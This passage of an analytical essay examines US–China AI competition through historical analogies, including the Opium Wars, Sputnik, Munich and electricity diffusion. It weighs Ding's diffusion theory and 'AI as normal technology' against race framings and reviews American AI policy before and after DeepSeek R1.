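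Their recent plans reflect this. In January 2026 eight government departments, including the industry ministry, issued a plan to secure the supply of core AI technologies by 2027 and to build AI into manufacturing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). The wider "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI across the economy. Xi said in July that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 AI plan set that figure as a target for 2030, so if he was counting the same industries, China has reached it four years early.

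Specialists disagree about whether Beijing also sees a race for the most capable models. Loke thinks Beijing believes it can win the competition through adoption. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, thinks the leadership probably sees falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and sums up its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". The lesson of the nineteenth century fits both views. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a leader who feared another 1839 would have good reason to want it first.

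Like the 1930s for Truman, the Opium Wars illustrate one danger vividly but offer little guidance about the opposite one. The Qing dynasty suffered because it changed too slowly, so its fate doesn't warn against haste. The Great Leap Forward does, and many Chinese leaders are old enough to have lived through it or grown up hearing about it. openDemocracy describes successful technology entrepreneurs who remember hunger and the Cultural Revolution, and who fear that adopting AI either too slowly or too fast could bring back poverty and chaos. Xi also worries about waste. In his speech of 20 January he told officials not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", and some Chinese data centres already stand half idle because local governments built more than was needed.

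### A memory the party teaches

Critics say the party keeps the memory of humiliation alive because it is useful. After troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the government filled school textbooks with patriotic themes and gave national humiliation more weight, according to Modern Diplomacy. The story presents the party as China's rescuer and makes a foreign chip embargo look like a new Opium War, for which citizens should be ready to make sacrifices. It is also selective about China's suffering. Two mainly internal rebellions in the mid-nineteenth century together killed more people than the First World War, and the famine of 1958 to 1962 came after the humiliation had officially ended.

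But the memory is older than the party's use of it. In 1919, two years before the Communist Party was founded, Chinese crowds protested when the Treaty of Versailles gave German-held territory in Shandong to Japan. In the 1920s the Communists and their Nationalist rivals both appealed to the same anger. The party has chosen which parts of the history to stress, but the treaties and the Japanese invasion did happen. After decades of teaching this history in schools, the government will also have officials who believe it.

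It is harder to tell how much the memory affects what ordinary people think of AI. openDemocracy cites a Stanford University study in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, against 38 percent of Americans, and connects the difference to memories of poverty and humiliation. A simpler explanation is that forty years of rapidly rising incomes have made people welcome new technology.

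### Xu Chenggang's different lesson

The economist Xu Chenggang accepts that industrial revolutions decide the fate of nations, but thinks the party has misunderstood why China missed them. His *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, published soon after the 2017 plan, argued that every technological revolution had come from entrepreneurs competing in markets, and that governments that plan can only follow. He wrote that China's real problem was low productivity across the whole economy, at 15 to 30 percent of the average for rich countries, and that a few advanced industries would not fix it.

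Xu also drew a warning from the first industrial revolutions, which impressed some intellectuals so much that they believed people could now understand and direct a whole society. This belief led to central planning, under which a third of humanity eventually lived. Some prominent Chinese figures were claiming that AI would finally make a planned economy work, and Xu thought they were repeating the mistake.

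The war of 1894 supports him. China had spent thirty years buying the technology it lacked, and its navy was about twice the size of Japan's. But its northern and southern fleets competed for money, its state-supervised factories were corrupt and expensive, and its two best battleships ran out of ammunition in the decisive battle. Japan had reformed its government, law and banks as well as its weapons. The Chinese writer Wang Tao had warned decades earlier against "superficial imitation", and after the defeat the translator Yan Fu argued that Western strength came from ideas and institutions. A historian could therefore agree that the backward get beaten and still conclude that China was backward mainly in its institutions.

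In 2026 Xu and Di Guo extended the argument to the present. They write that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside "advanced democratic capitalism", because a long series of inventions needs secure property, enforceable contracts and customers with money to spend. They argue that an authoritarian state can produce a single success such as Sputnik or DeepSeek, but that the Soviet Union could not keep up when computers transformed the economy. They see similar weaknesses in China, where prices have been falling and households receive too little of the national income to buy what the factories make. By their figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent.

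Their historical rule is too strong. Britain industrialised when only a small minority of men could vote, and Germany became a leader in chemicals and electrical engineering under an emperor. Property rights and competition are more plausibly necessary than democracy. China has also become the world's leading producer in several industries despite its institutions. American Affairs lists electric vehicles, batteries, drones, high-speed rail and 5G networks, and notes that Chinese yards build almost half the world's ships by tonnage, while American yards build less than 0.2 percent. Xi claimed in January that China was level with or ahead of the leaders in more and more fields.

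Xu can reply that private companies did much of this work, in fierce competition with one another, and that most of the underlying inventions came from elsewhere. The party has accepted part of his argument by putting companies at the centre of its new whole-of-nation system, though without the independent courts that he thinks they need. In AI, Chinese developers have so far mostly followed American ones, as Xu earlier said planners would. The evidence gives less support to his newer warning, made with Guo, that China could fall permanently behind. Almost two years after R1, China's best models are still only some months behind the American leaders.

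## Electricity and steam as analogies for a contest without a finish line

People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project think a gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models could decide everything, while those who compare it to electricity think the gap matters much less. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. At first, owners typically replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. If AI is like electricity, the country whose firms reorganise best will gain most, regardless of which country built the best model.

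The analogies with electricity and steam fit the contest over economic adoption, which has no finish line. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as entering orbit and landing on the Moon, whereas AI development is continuous. Scott's conclusion that nobody can win an AI race goes too far, because the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power even though no single date marks the change.

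### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that long-run growth comes from using a general-purpose technology across many sectors, and he opposes the theory of leading sectors. In that theory, a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. Its firms enter those industries first, earn monopoly-like profits and keep rivals out. Wellisz (2024) contrasts the two positions in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund.

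Ding argues that such a technology takes decades to raise productivity because each industry must first make further inventions and changes of its own. This delay gives other countries time to learn the original invention, so countries then differ mainly in how widely and how well their firms use it. The ones that do this best have faster productivity growth for a long time, and eventually more power.

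In Ding's view, a broad supply of engineering skills allows a country to do this. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a technology, but adapting it to mines, mills and offices takes thousands of ordinary engineers. He calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". In the first industrial revolution this included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and in the third, university degrees in computer science.

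### Three industrial revolutions

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarises the three historical cases on which he tests the theory. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, and trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. As a result, mechanisation spread beyond a few industries to the wider economy.

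In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany had the leading chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but the United States grew faster than either Germany or Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used in almost every branch of industry. He does not consider electricity the main cause of America's rise in this period, so people who call AI "the new electricity" are drawing more on his general reasoning than on his account of the history.

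Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, semiconductors and computer hardware, so the theory of leading sectors implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but it did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* gives Ding's explanation that America had more software engineers and computer scientists and used computers more widely. American productivity then surged in the 1990s, while computers did much less for Japan's service industries.

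David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, by Ding's count, so it would have needed roughly twice America's output per person to match the American economy. Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform, which he thinks explains more than technology does. Ding answers that Japan reached 71 percent of American GDP in the early 1990s, higher than China's current figure of about 65 percent. This shows that Japan's challenge was serious, but not that poor diffusion ended it. Japan's property and stock markets also crashed at the start of the 1990s, and it is hard to separate the effects of the crash from those of poor diffusion.

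Kang notes that a country with four times America's population needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population is expensive to look after. If Kang is right, China could catch up without being especially good at adopting AI.

### How widely each country uses AI

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that observers overrate China because they count papers, start-ups and models. In 2018, over 85 percent of American firms had adopted cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their operations. An index of access to and use of information technology ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States.

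Ding offers several reasons. Censorship and rules on where data may be stored make it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services, and large state companies hesitate to trust their data to the cloud. China also has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its universities work less with industry. Mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly, but he considers them exceptions.

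Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and at least one thing has changed. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but in 2024 China installed 54 percent of the world's new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Ordinary people have also taken up AI quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier, and about 600 million by the end of the year.

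American use has also grown fast from a low base. Gallup found in 2025 that AI use at work had nearly doubled in two years, with 40 percent of employees using it at least a few times a year (cited in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). Firms were slower. According to the Census Bureau, just under 10 percent used AI to produce goods or services in August 2025 and about 18 percent did in early 2026, though the bureau had broadened its question by then. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that firms also lagged behind workers in adopting electricity and the personal computer. It reports that private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, though that spending mostly reflects investors' expectations.

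These numbers do not show which country is ahead, because the Chinese figure counts people, including occasional chatbot users, and the Census figure counts firms. Neither measures whether anyone has reorganised their work, which is what mattered with electricity. Ding's gap still seems plausible for business software, where his evidence was strongest, but it would be rash to assume that Chinese factories are behind.

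### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on similar history to predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that institutions will shape its effects. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

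They distinguish four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model removes only some of them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better technology has long existed.

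Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), credits Ding as an influence and warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the model automatically, which shows how quickly a product change can remove an obstacle.

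How slowly a technology seems to spread depends partly on the starting date chosen. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* counts fourteen years from the breakthrough to the first usable product for electricity, and six for both computing and AI. A mass standard followed about four years later in each case. For AI, the three milestones are the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. But hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2, so AI's close match with the personal computer is partly due to the choice of dates.

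Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even from rapidly improving models. Their position is consistent, so AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 do not refute it, but evidence about jobs and firms could. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other work. This early effect is some evidence against the view that little will happen for decades, though it is still small in the economy as a whole.

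Slow diffusion is also little comfort in a conflict. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. Their argument about misuse relies instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences. A government could therefore accept everything they say about the economy and still worry about a rival's lead of a few months in cyber operations.

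### The policy that follows

A government that took diffusion seriously would spend more on ordinary engineers and on helping firms use AI. It would set technical standards so that a hospital or a small manufacturer could tell which products were safe and compatible with its existing systems. It would also admit foreign students. Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win this contest but that its policymakers are fixated on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. He calls it self-destructive to shut out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

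His theory gives less reason to oppose the export controls on chips. Chips train new models and run existing ones for millions of users, so a shortage slows adoption as well as invention. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* makes the related point that if computing power and other infrastructure are scarce, the advantage goes to whoever controls the channels through which others access AI.

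Washington already follows some of this advice. Ding praises the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a long-term investment in skills, provided the government carries them out in full. Scott criticises America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which proposes more than 90 actions, for treating AI as something to win. But the plan also contains a good deal of diffusion policy. It calls slow adoption by large organisations a bottleneck, and recommends worker training, industry-specific standards and places where companies can test AI under lighter rules.

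Beijing has gone further, at least on paper. The 2017 plan aimed at leadership in innovation, but the "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for use. They call for AI devices, agents and other applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ding also sees the idea in Xi's phrase "new quality productive forces", which officials connect with spreading digital technology through the economy. But a factory manager can help meet such targets by installing an AI system to satisfy an official, without changing how the factory works. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. In China, the officials responsible for achieving it will often decide.

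### Could AI invent its successors?

The main objection to the analogy is that AI may help to invent its successors, which electricity did not do. Supporters of a state-led programme raise the same point about the atomic bomb. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI systems could fully build their own successors, and by late 2026 AI is already doing a growing share of AI research. If this widened the leader's lead, it would undermine Ding's claim that the original inventor loses its advantage.

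*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that AI might also speed up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its deployment. Unlike an electric motor, it might tell the owner how to rearrange the factory. On this view, slow adoption so far proves little, because current systems cannot yet do these things. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens likewise objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

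Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers need feedback from real use before they can make the next advance. A self-driving car has to drive on real roads, and a medical system has to treat patients whose recovery takes months. Computing offers a precedent for their view. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet the effect on productivity took decades to appear.

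Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is more convincing about adoption than about invention. Regulation, liability and the time needed to build power lines will slow AI's spread however capable it becomes. But mathematics and much software research need little contact with the outside world, and military planners may not wait for ordinary firms to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

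### Testing the analogy

The diffusion argument is itself a historical analogy, drawn from steam, machine tools and computers, though people who dislike the language of a race sometimes present it as a sober alternative to such analogies. It rests on only three industrial revolutions, which historians interpret knowing who won. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, so a government might train engineers for AI and later discover that green energy mattered more. Ding answers that researchers can estimate a technology's breadth early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention it. Drezner's objection is weak in the case of AI, because people already use it in so many kinds of work.

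AI is structurally similar to electricity if firms still have to reorganise before they benefit, and their slow progress so far suggests that they do. It is more doubtful that they will need the same broad supply of skills. In all of Ding's cases, people had to learn the engineering before they could spread the technology. AI agents can now do much of the software work needed to fit AI to a business, so a country short of engineers could use them to fill part of the gap. China's shortage of AI practitioners would then matter less than Ding expects, and its shortage of computing power would matter more.

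## Do analogies guide decisions or justify them?

A policymaker who thinks of AI as another atomic bomb has reason to choose different policies from one who thinks of it as another electricity. But which comparison is better matters only if policymakers use comparisons to reach decisions, rather than to justify decisions they have already made.

Many scholars believe that analogies guide decisions. A leader facing something unfamiliar looks for a similar past event, and the similarity affects which options the leader takes seriously. The historian Ernest May, whom Khong cites, collected many American examples in the 1970s and thought the analogies had nearly always misled officials. Sceptics reply that leaders choose on ideology, party or interest, and afterwards pick a past event that makes the choice look wise. There are enough past events to find one for almost any policy. If the sceptics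 are right, pointing out the flaws in the Sputnik comparison will not change American policy on AI, because the people who make the comparison will find another argument.

Scholars can read the same episode either way. In 1956, after President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt seized the Suez Canal, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to Eisenhower that this was the opening move in a planned campaign, like Hitler's early steps in the 1930s. Khong thinks Eden, who had judged Hitler better than most, believed the comparison and that it helped convince him he had to act. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, treats the letter as an attempt to sell a bad war by making it look like an earlier good one. Eden could have believed the comparison and also used it to sell the war, and we can't tell from a letter written to win over an ally whether the belief or the policy came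 first.

### Johnson and the lesson of Korea

Khong looked for better evidence in the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. In July, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send another 100,000 troops to South Vietnam, whose government was losing to a communist insurgency backed by the North. Khong listed the ten analogies that officials used most often about Vietnam in public between 1950 and 1966, and the ten they used most often in private. Korea topped both lists. The private list is better evidence that analogies guided decisions, because officials who used history only to justify the war to the public would have had little reason to mention it in private.

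President Johnson's advisers brought up Munich at important moments. At a National Security Council meeting on 21 July 1965, George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against sending more troops to Vietnam, and three of Johnson's senior advisers attacked his case in turn. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, then asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

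Such remarks show that officials were thinking about the past, but not that it changed what they did. Khong therefore compared Johnson's options with the lessons of each past event. Johnson could withdraw, hold on with the forces already there, send the extra troops his commanders wanted, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or bomb the North much more heavily.

Someone who thought of Munich would reject withdrawal but have no reason to prefer one forceful option to another. Someone who thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists had defeated the French in 1954, would expect American troops to fail too and want to withdraw, as Ball did. In Korea, American troops had saved the non-communist South, which suggested that intervention could work, but China had entered the war when they advanced too far north. This lesson pointed to a more specific course, which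 was to send troops but avoid anything that might bring China in. Johnson followed that course when he sent troops, increased the bombing gradually and did not invade the North.

Khong argues that hostility to communism, or fear of being blamed for losing a country, can explain why Johnson fought but not why he limited the war the way he did. Khong also thinks the analogies affected how officials interpreted news from Vietnam. A report that the South Vietnamese army was collapsing could mean that it needed American help, as the South Koreans had in 1950, or that the cause was as hopeless as it had been for the French.

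Domestic politics may explain more of the decision than Khong allows. That month Johnson was trying to get Medicare and the Voting Rights Act through Congress, and calling up the reserves would have started a debate that could have endangered them. The middle option therefore suited him whatever he thought about Korea. On 17 July, four days before Lodge spoke, the deputy secretary of defense, Cyrus Vance, also cabled his chief that Johnson intended at that point to approve the deployment, so the meeting of 21 July may have been partly for show, even though it was private. Khong's interviews with Ball and several other participants took place about two decades later, when they had reputations to protect.

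These objections weaken the evidence from July 1965 more than they do the pattern over several years, because officials were comparing Vietnam with Korea in private well before Johnson had any decision to justify.

Officials' private use of an analogy does not always mean that the analogy came before the conclusion, however. Mumford thinks that politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to serve an ideology since the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he also describes how officials used them among themselves. The day after the attacks, President George W. Bush complained that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991, which he called the wrong analogy. He had Vietnam in mind and wanted to prepare the public for a long war. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, thought of Vietnam because he saw no coherent plan, while his secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, took it as a reason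 never to pause the bombing. All three men thought of Vietnam, but each probably drew a lesson from it that he was already inclined to believe.

### Congress and the Gulf War

Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested the question on a much larger group, the members of Congress who voted in January 1991 on whether to authorise war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush and his supporters equated Saddam Hussein with Hitler, a comparison that met little serious opposition, according to Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*. Many opponents of the war feared another Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke found that ideology and party determined what members chose, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify their choices afterwards.

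The votes make this plausible. In the House, 164 of 167 Republicans voted for war, and 179 of 265 Democrats voted against it. Party alone, without any reference to Munich or Vietnam, would have correctly predicted about four in five votes in the House and almost nine in ten in the Senate.

But past wars may also have shaped members' ideologies. If the Vietnam War had made a young Democrat wary of using force for the rest of his life, its lesson influenced his 1991 vote through his ideology. A test that compares the effects of ideology and analogies would attribute that influence entirely to ideology. Taylor and Rourke's result is therefore good evidence that speeches about Munich changed few minds that winter, but much weaker evidence that past wars do not affect what politicians believe.

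Taylor and Rourke also studied a different kind of decision from Khong's. Johnson and his advisers were designing a policy, in meetings where they could change each other's minds. Members of Congress were voting on a policy that a president had already designed, and they spoke for voters to hear. Analogies have more chance to influence the design of a policy than a vote on it. For AI, the best places to look for that influence are therefore the White House and the agencies that draft orders and export rules. Floor speeches such as Schumer's are much easier to find, but they are weaker evidence of how anyone decided.

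An analogy introduced after a decision can still affect what happens next. According to Duck of Minerva's *Analogies of War*, George W. Bush's administration decided to keep a large force in Iraq for years, then compared the mission to the long American presence in South Korea. The essay argues that this narrowed the debate. People discussing Korea focus on how American troops should stay and give less attention to the option of leaving.

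### What persuades the public

The sceptical answer assumes that citing history persuades people, since otherwise leaders would gain nothing by it. Blair and colleagues tested this in three survey experiments on 4,444 Americans in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a president facing an imaginary crisis in 2030. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force. Some participants read that he compared giving way to the Munich Agreement, while a control group read about the same decision with no justification. In other scenarios, the president cites the Cuban missile crisis when he blockades a Chinese base in Panama, or the Bosnian War when he sends troops to protect the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar.

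On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect generally held for Republicans and Democrats, and for hawks and doves. It was unclear in a scenario where the president orders a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites and cites the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War. Those analogies were arguments against overthrowing the Iranian government, which he had decided not to do, and did not directly support the strike.

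The analogies also improved the president's image. The share of people who saw him as having qualities such as competence and intelligence rose by 14.2 points, nearly twice the gain for the policy. A politician therefore has a good reason to cite history even when it played no part in the decision.

The third experiment, which used the Taiwan scenario again, compared the Munich analogy with other justifications. The analogy was more persuasive than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but showed no clear difference from a recommendation by experts at the State and Defense Departments. This complicates the sceptics' view, because if experts persuade people just as well, it is not obvious why politicians cite history so often. Blair and colleagues suggest that analogies may also help leaders make up their own minds, as Khong believes, or that leaders may overestimate how much analogies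 sway the public. History may also be more convenient, since a president can cite Munich without needing experts to agree.

Analogies in real speeches have been less persuasive. *Your Past is my Present* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) tested excerpts from speeches that President Volodymyr Zelensky gave to foreign audiences after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He reminded the British of the Second World War, Americans of Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, and Germans and Israelis of the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred the intended emotions in all four countries, but they raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little.

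Zelensky was a foreigner asking for help, which may be part of the reason. People had also been following a real war and had probably settled their views on it, whereas Blair's participants read about a fictional crisis and, in most cases, saw no competing argument. Most Americans had never heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, so the Sputnik comparison reached an audience with few settled views and had a better chance of influencing them than Zelensky's comparisons did.

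Neither study can show why a leader chose a policy, because the researchers fixed the policy in advance and measured only how the audience reacted. But leaders are also an audience for their advisers. Blair and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that experiments on the public tend to give similar results with elites. They expect their own results to hold for elites too, though they have not tested this. If they are right, an adviser who compares R1 to Sputnik in a meeting might modestly increase a president's confidence in a plan. That could decide a close question but is unlikely to reverse a firm view. Officials may also resist the analogy more than the public does, because in a real meeting someone like Ball may argue against it.

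### Who talks about a race

Writers began describing AI as a contest well before DeepSeek. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. They counted any description of AI as a competition, from "arms race" and "Sputnik moment" to "battle for talent". They treated competition as a frame, a way of describing an issue that selects what counts as the problem and as a solution. They also noted whether the speaker was explaining the world, calling for change or criticising the frame.

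In CSET's count, the number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. The plan therefore cannot be the source of the frame, although the count also includes rivalry between companies. Most uses of the frame were explanations. In the United States, the people who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, all of which had programmes or products to promote. CSET did not report historical analogies separately from other talk of competition, so its figures are only a rough guide to how often people invoked Sputnik or the Cold War.

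Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) gives more detail on the industry's part. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's planned AI strategy mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the same submission's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argues that companies and politicians use the race to present deregulation as a matter of national security.

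Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has called for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, which suggests that the race does not naturally lead to one policy.

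A company can believe an argument that also makes it money. Transformer accepts that some of the people making the race argument are sincere, and someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power has good reason to work on it. Aschenbrenner, who made the case for a government superintelligence project, soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may have seen a chance to profit from the idea of a race, or he may have invested in what he believed. Transformer discloses a connection of its own, as its main funder also supported CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the organisations that it thinks influenced the Biden administration's approach to China.

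Officials do not always believe what companies tell them. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The argument over DeepSeek's R1 model shows how much people's existing commitments affected what they saw in it. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines what the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications designed to comply with American export rules. American officials took this as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua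 took it as evidence that the controls had failed and only pushed Chinese firms to innovate. Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

American officials had a similar reaction to how little computing power R1 had needed. They argued that the country needed to build data centres faster, though R1's efficiency could also have suggested that it needed fewer. Their argument is reasonable, since cheaper AI may lead people to use much more of it. Still, R1 seems to have given officials on both sides new support for policies they already favoured, as the sceptics would expect.

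Liu and Widder think talk of a race also affects policy. In their account, claims about a race help governments authorise spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that there is a race. If so, an argument that began as an excuse for one policy can help cause the next one. But Liu and Widder compared texts, which cannot show that any particular budget or rule depended on what people said. Showing that would require looking at the policies and their dates.

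### American policy before and after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, and Andreessen compared it to Sputnik on 26 January. His comparison cannot have influenced anything the government did before then. But people had been calling other events in AI Sputnik moments since 2017, and those earlier comparisons could have influenced government decisions.

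| | Before 26 January 2025 | After 26 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip exports** | October 2022: Biden restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. October 2023: he extends the limits to the H800. January 2025: he issues a rule limiting chip exports worldwide. | April 2025: Trump restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. May: he drops Biden's worldwide rule and backs sales to the Gulf. Summer: he allows the H20 again. December: he agrees to sales of the stronger H200. |
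| **Regulation** | October 2023: Biden signs his order on AI safety. 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it. 23 January: Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days. | May 2025: the House votes for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. July: the Senate removes the ban, and Trump launches the AI Action Plan. |
| **Spending** | August 2022: Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act. 2021–2024: the Pentagon's AI budget request rises from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. 21 January 2025: Trump announces Stargate, which private investors fund. | May 2025: the White House proposes cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. November: Trump launches the Genesis Mission without new money. |

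Among chip decisions, the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 is the best candidate for one that the Sputnik analogy guided. The H20 was the most capable Nvidia chip that China could still buy legally, and R1 had just shown how much Chinese developers could do with limited hardware. But some officials had already considered restricting the chip under Biden, and an official could have found R1 alarming without thinking of Sputnik. The restriction also differs from the main American response to Sputnik, which was to build up the country's own science and rocketry. Cutting off a rival's supplies was the method of the Cold War embargo. And Trump reversed the H20 decision within months, while the Sputnik comparison was still in wide use.

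On regulation, the dates give even less support to the idea that the analogy guided decisions. After R1 became famous, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that the president "was right to rescind" Biden's order. Trump had rescinded it on the day DeepSeek released the model, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July. Sacks was justifying a decision that had already been made, and he did not pretend otherwise.

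The AI Action Plan followed a timetable that Trump had set before Andreessen's post. He called for the plan in his order of 23 January 2025, and it was launched exactly six months later, on 23 July (Glickman, Kak and West, 2026, *The Great AI Grift*). R1 may have influenced the plan's contents, since companies and officials had months to discuss it, but the goal was still the one in the January order, which was to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance".

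The vote on state laws is better evidence for the influence of race talk in general. Abiri reports that supporters of the ten-year ban warned that America would lose to China without it, and the House passed it on 22 May. The industry had used the same argument against the Californian bill a year earlier, so the argument did not depend on R1 or the comparison with Sputnik. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Fear of China was evidently not enough to win support for a policy that many senators disliked for other reasons.

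The Sputnik analogy should have had the most effect on spending, because its lesson is that government should pay for science and education. Congress acted on that lesson within a year of the 1957 launch, but in the year after R1 it passed no comparable law on AI. The White House proposed halving the budget of the agency that pays for much of the country's academic computer science, though Congress refused most of the cut. Schumer did ask for more investment, but he had already done so in May 2024, when he and three other senators published a plan for at least $32 billion a year of AI research outside defence.

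R1 therefore probably helped cause a temporary chip restriction and provided a new argument for several existing policies, but no measure in the table clearly depended on the Sputnik comparison. The government did not mobilise on the scale of 1958, which would have been the best evidence that the comparison guided its decisions.

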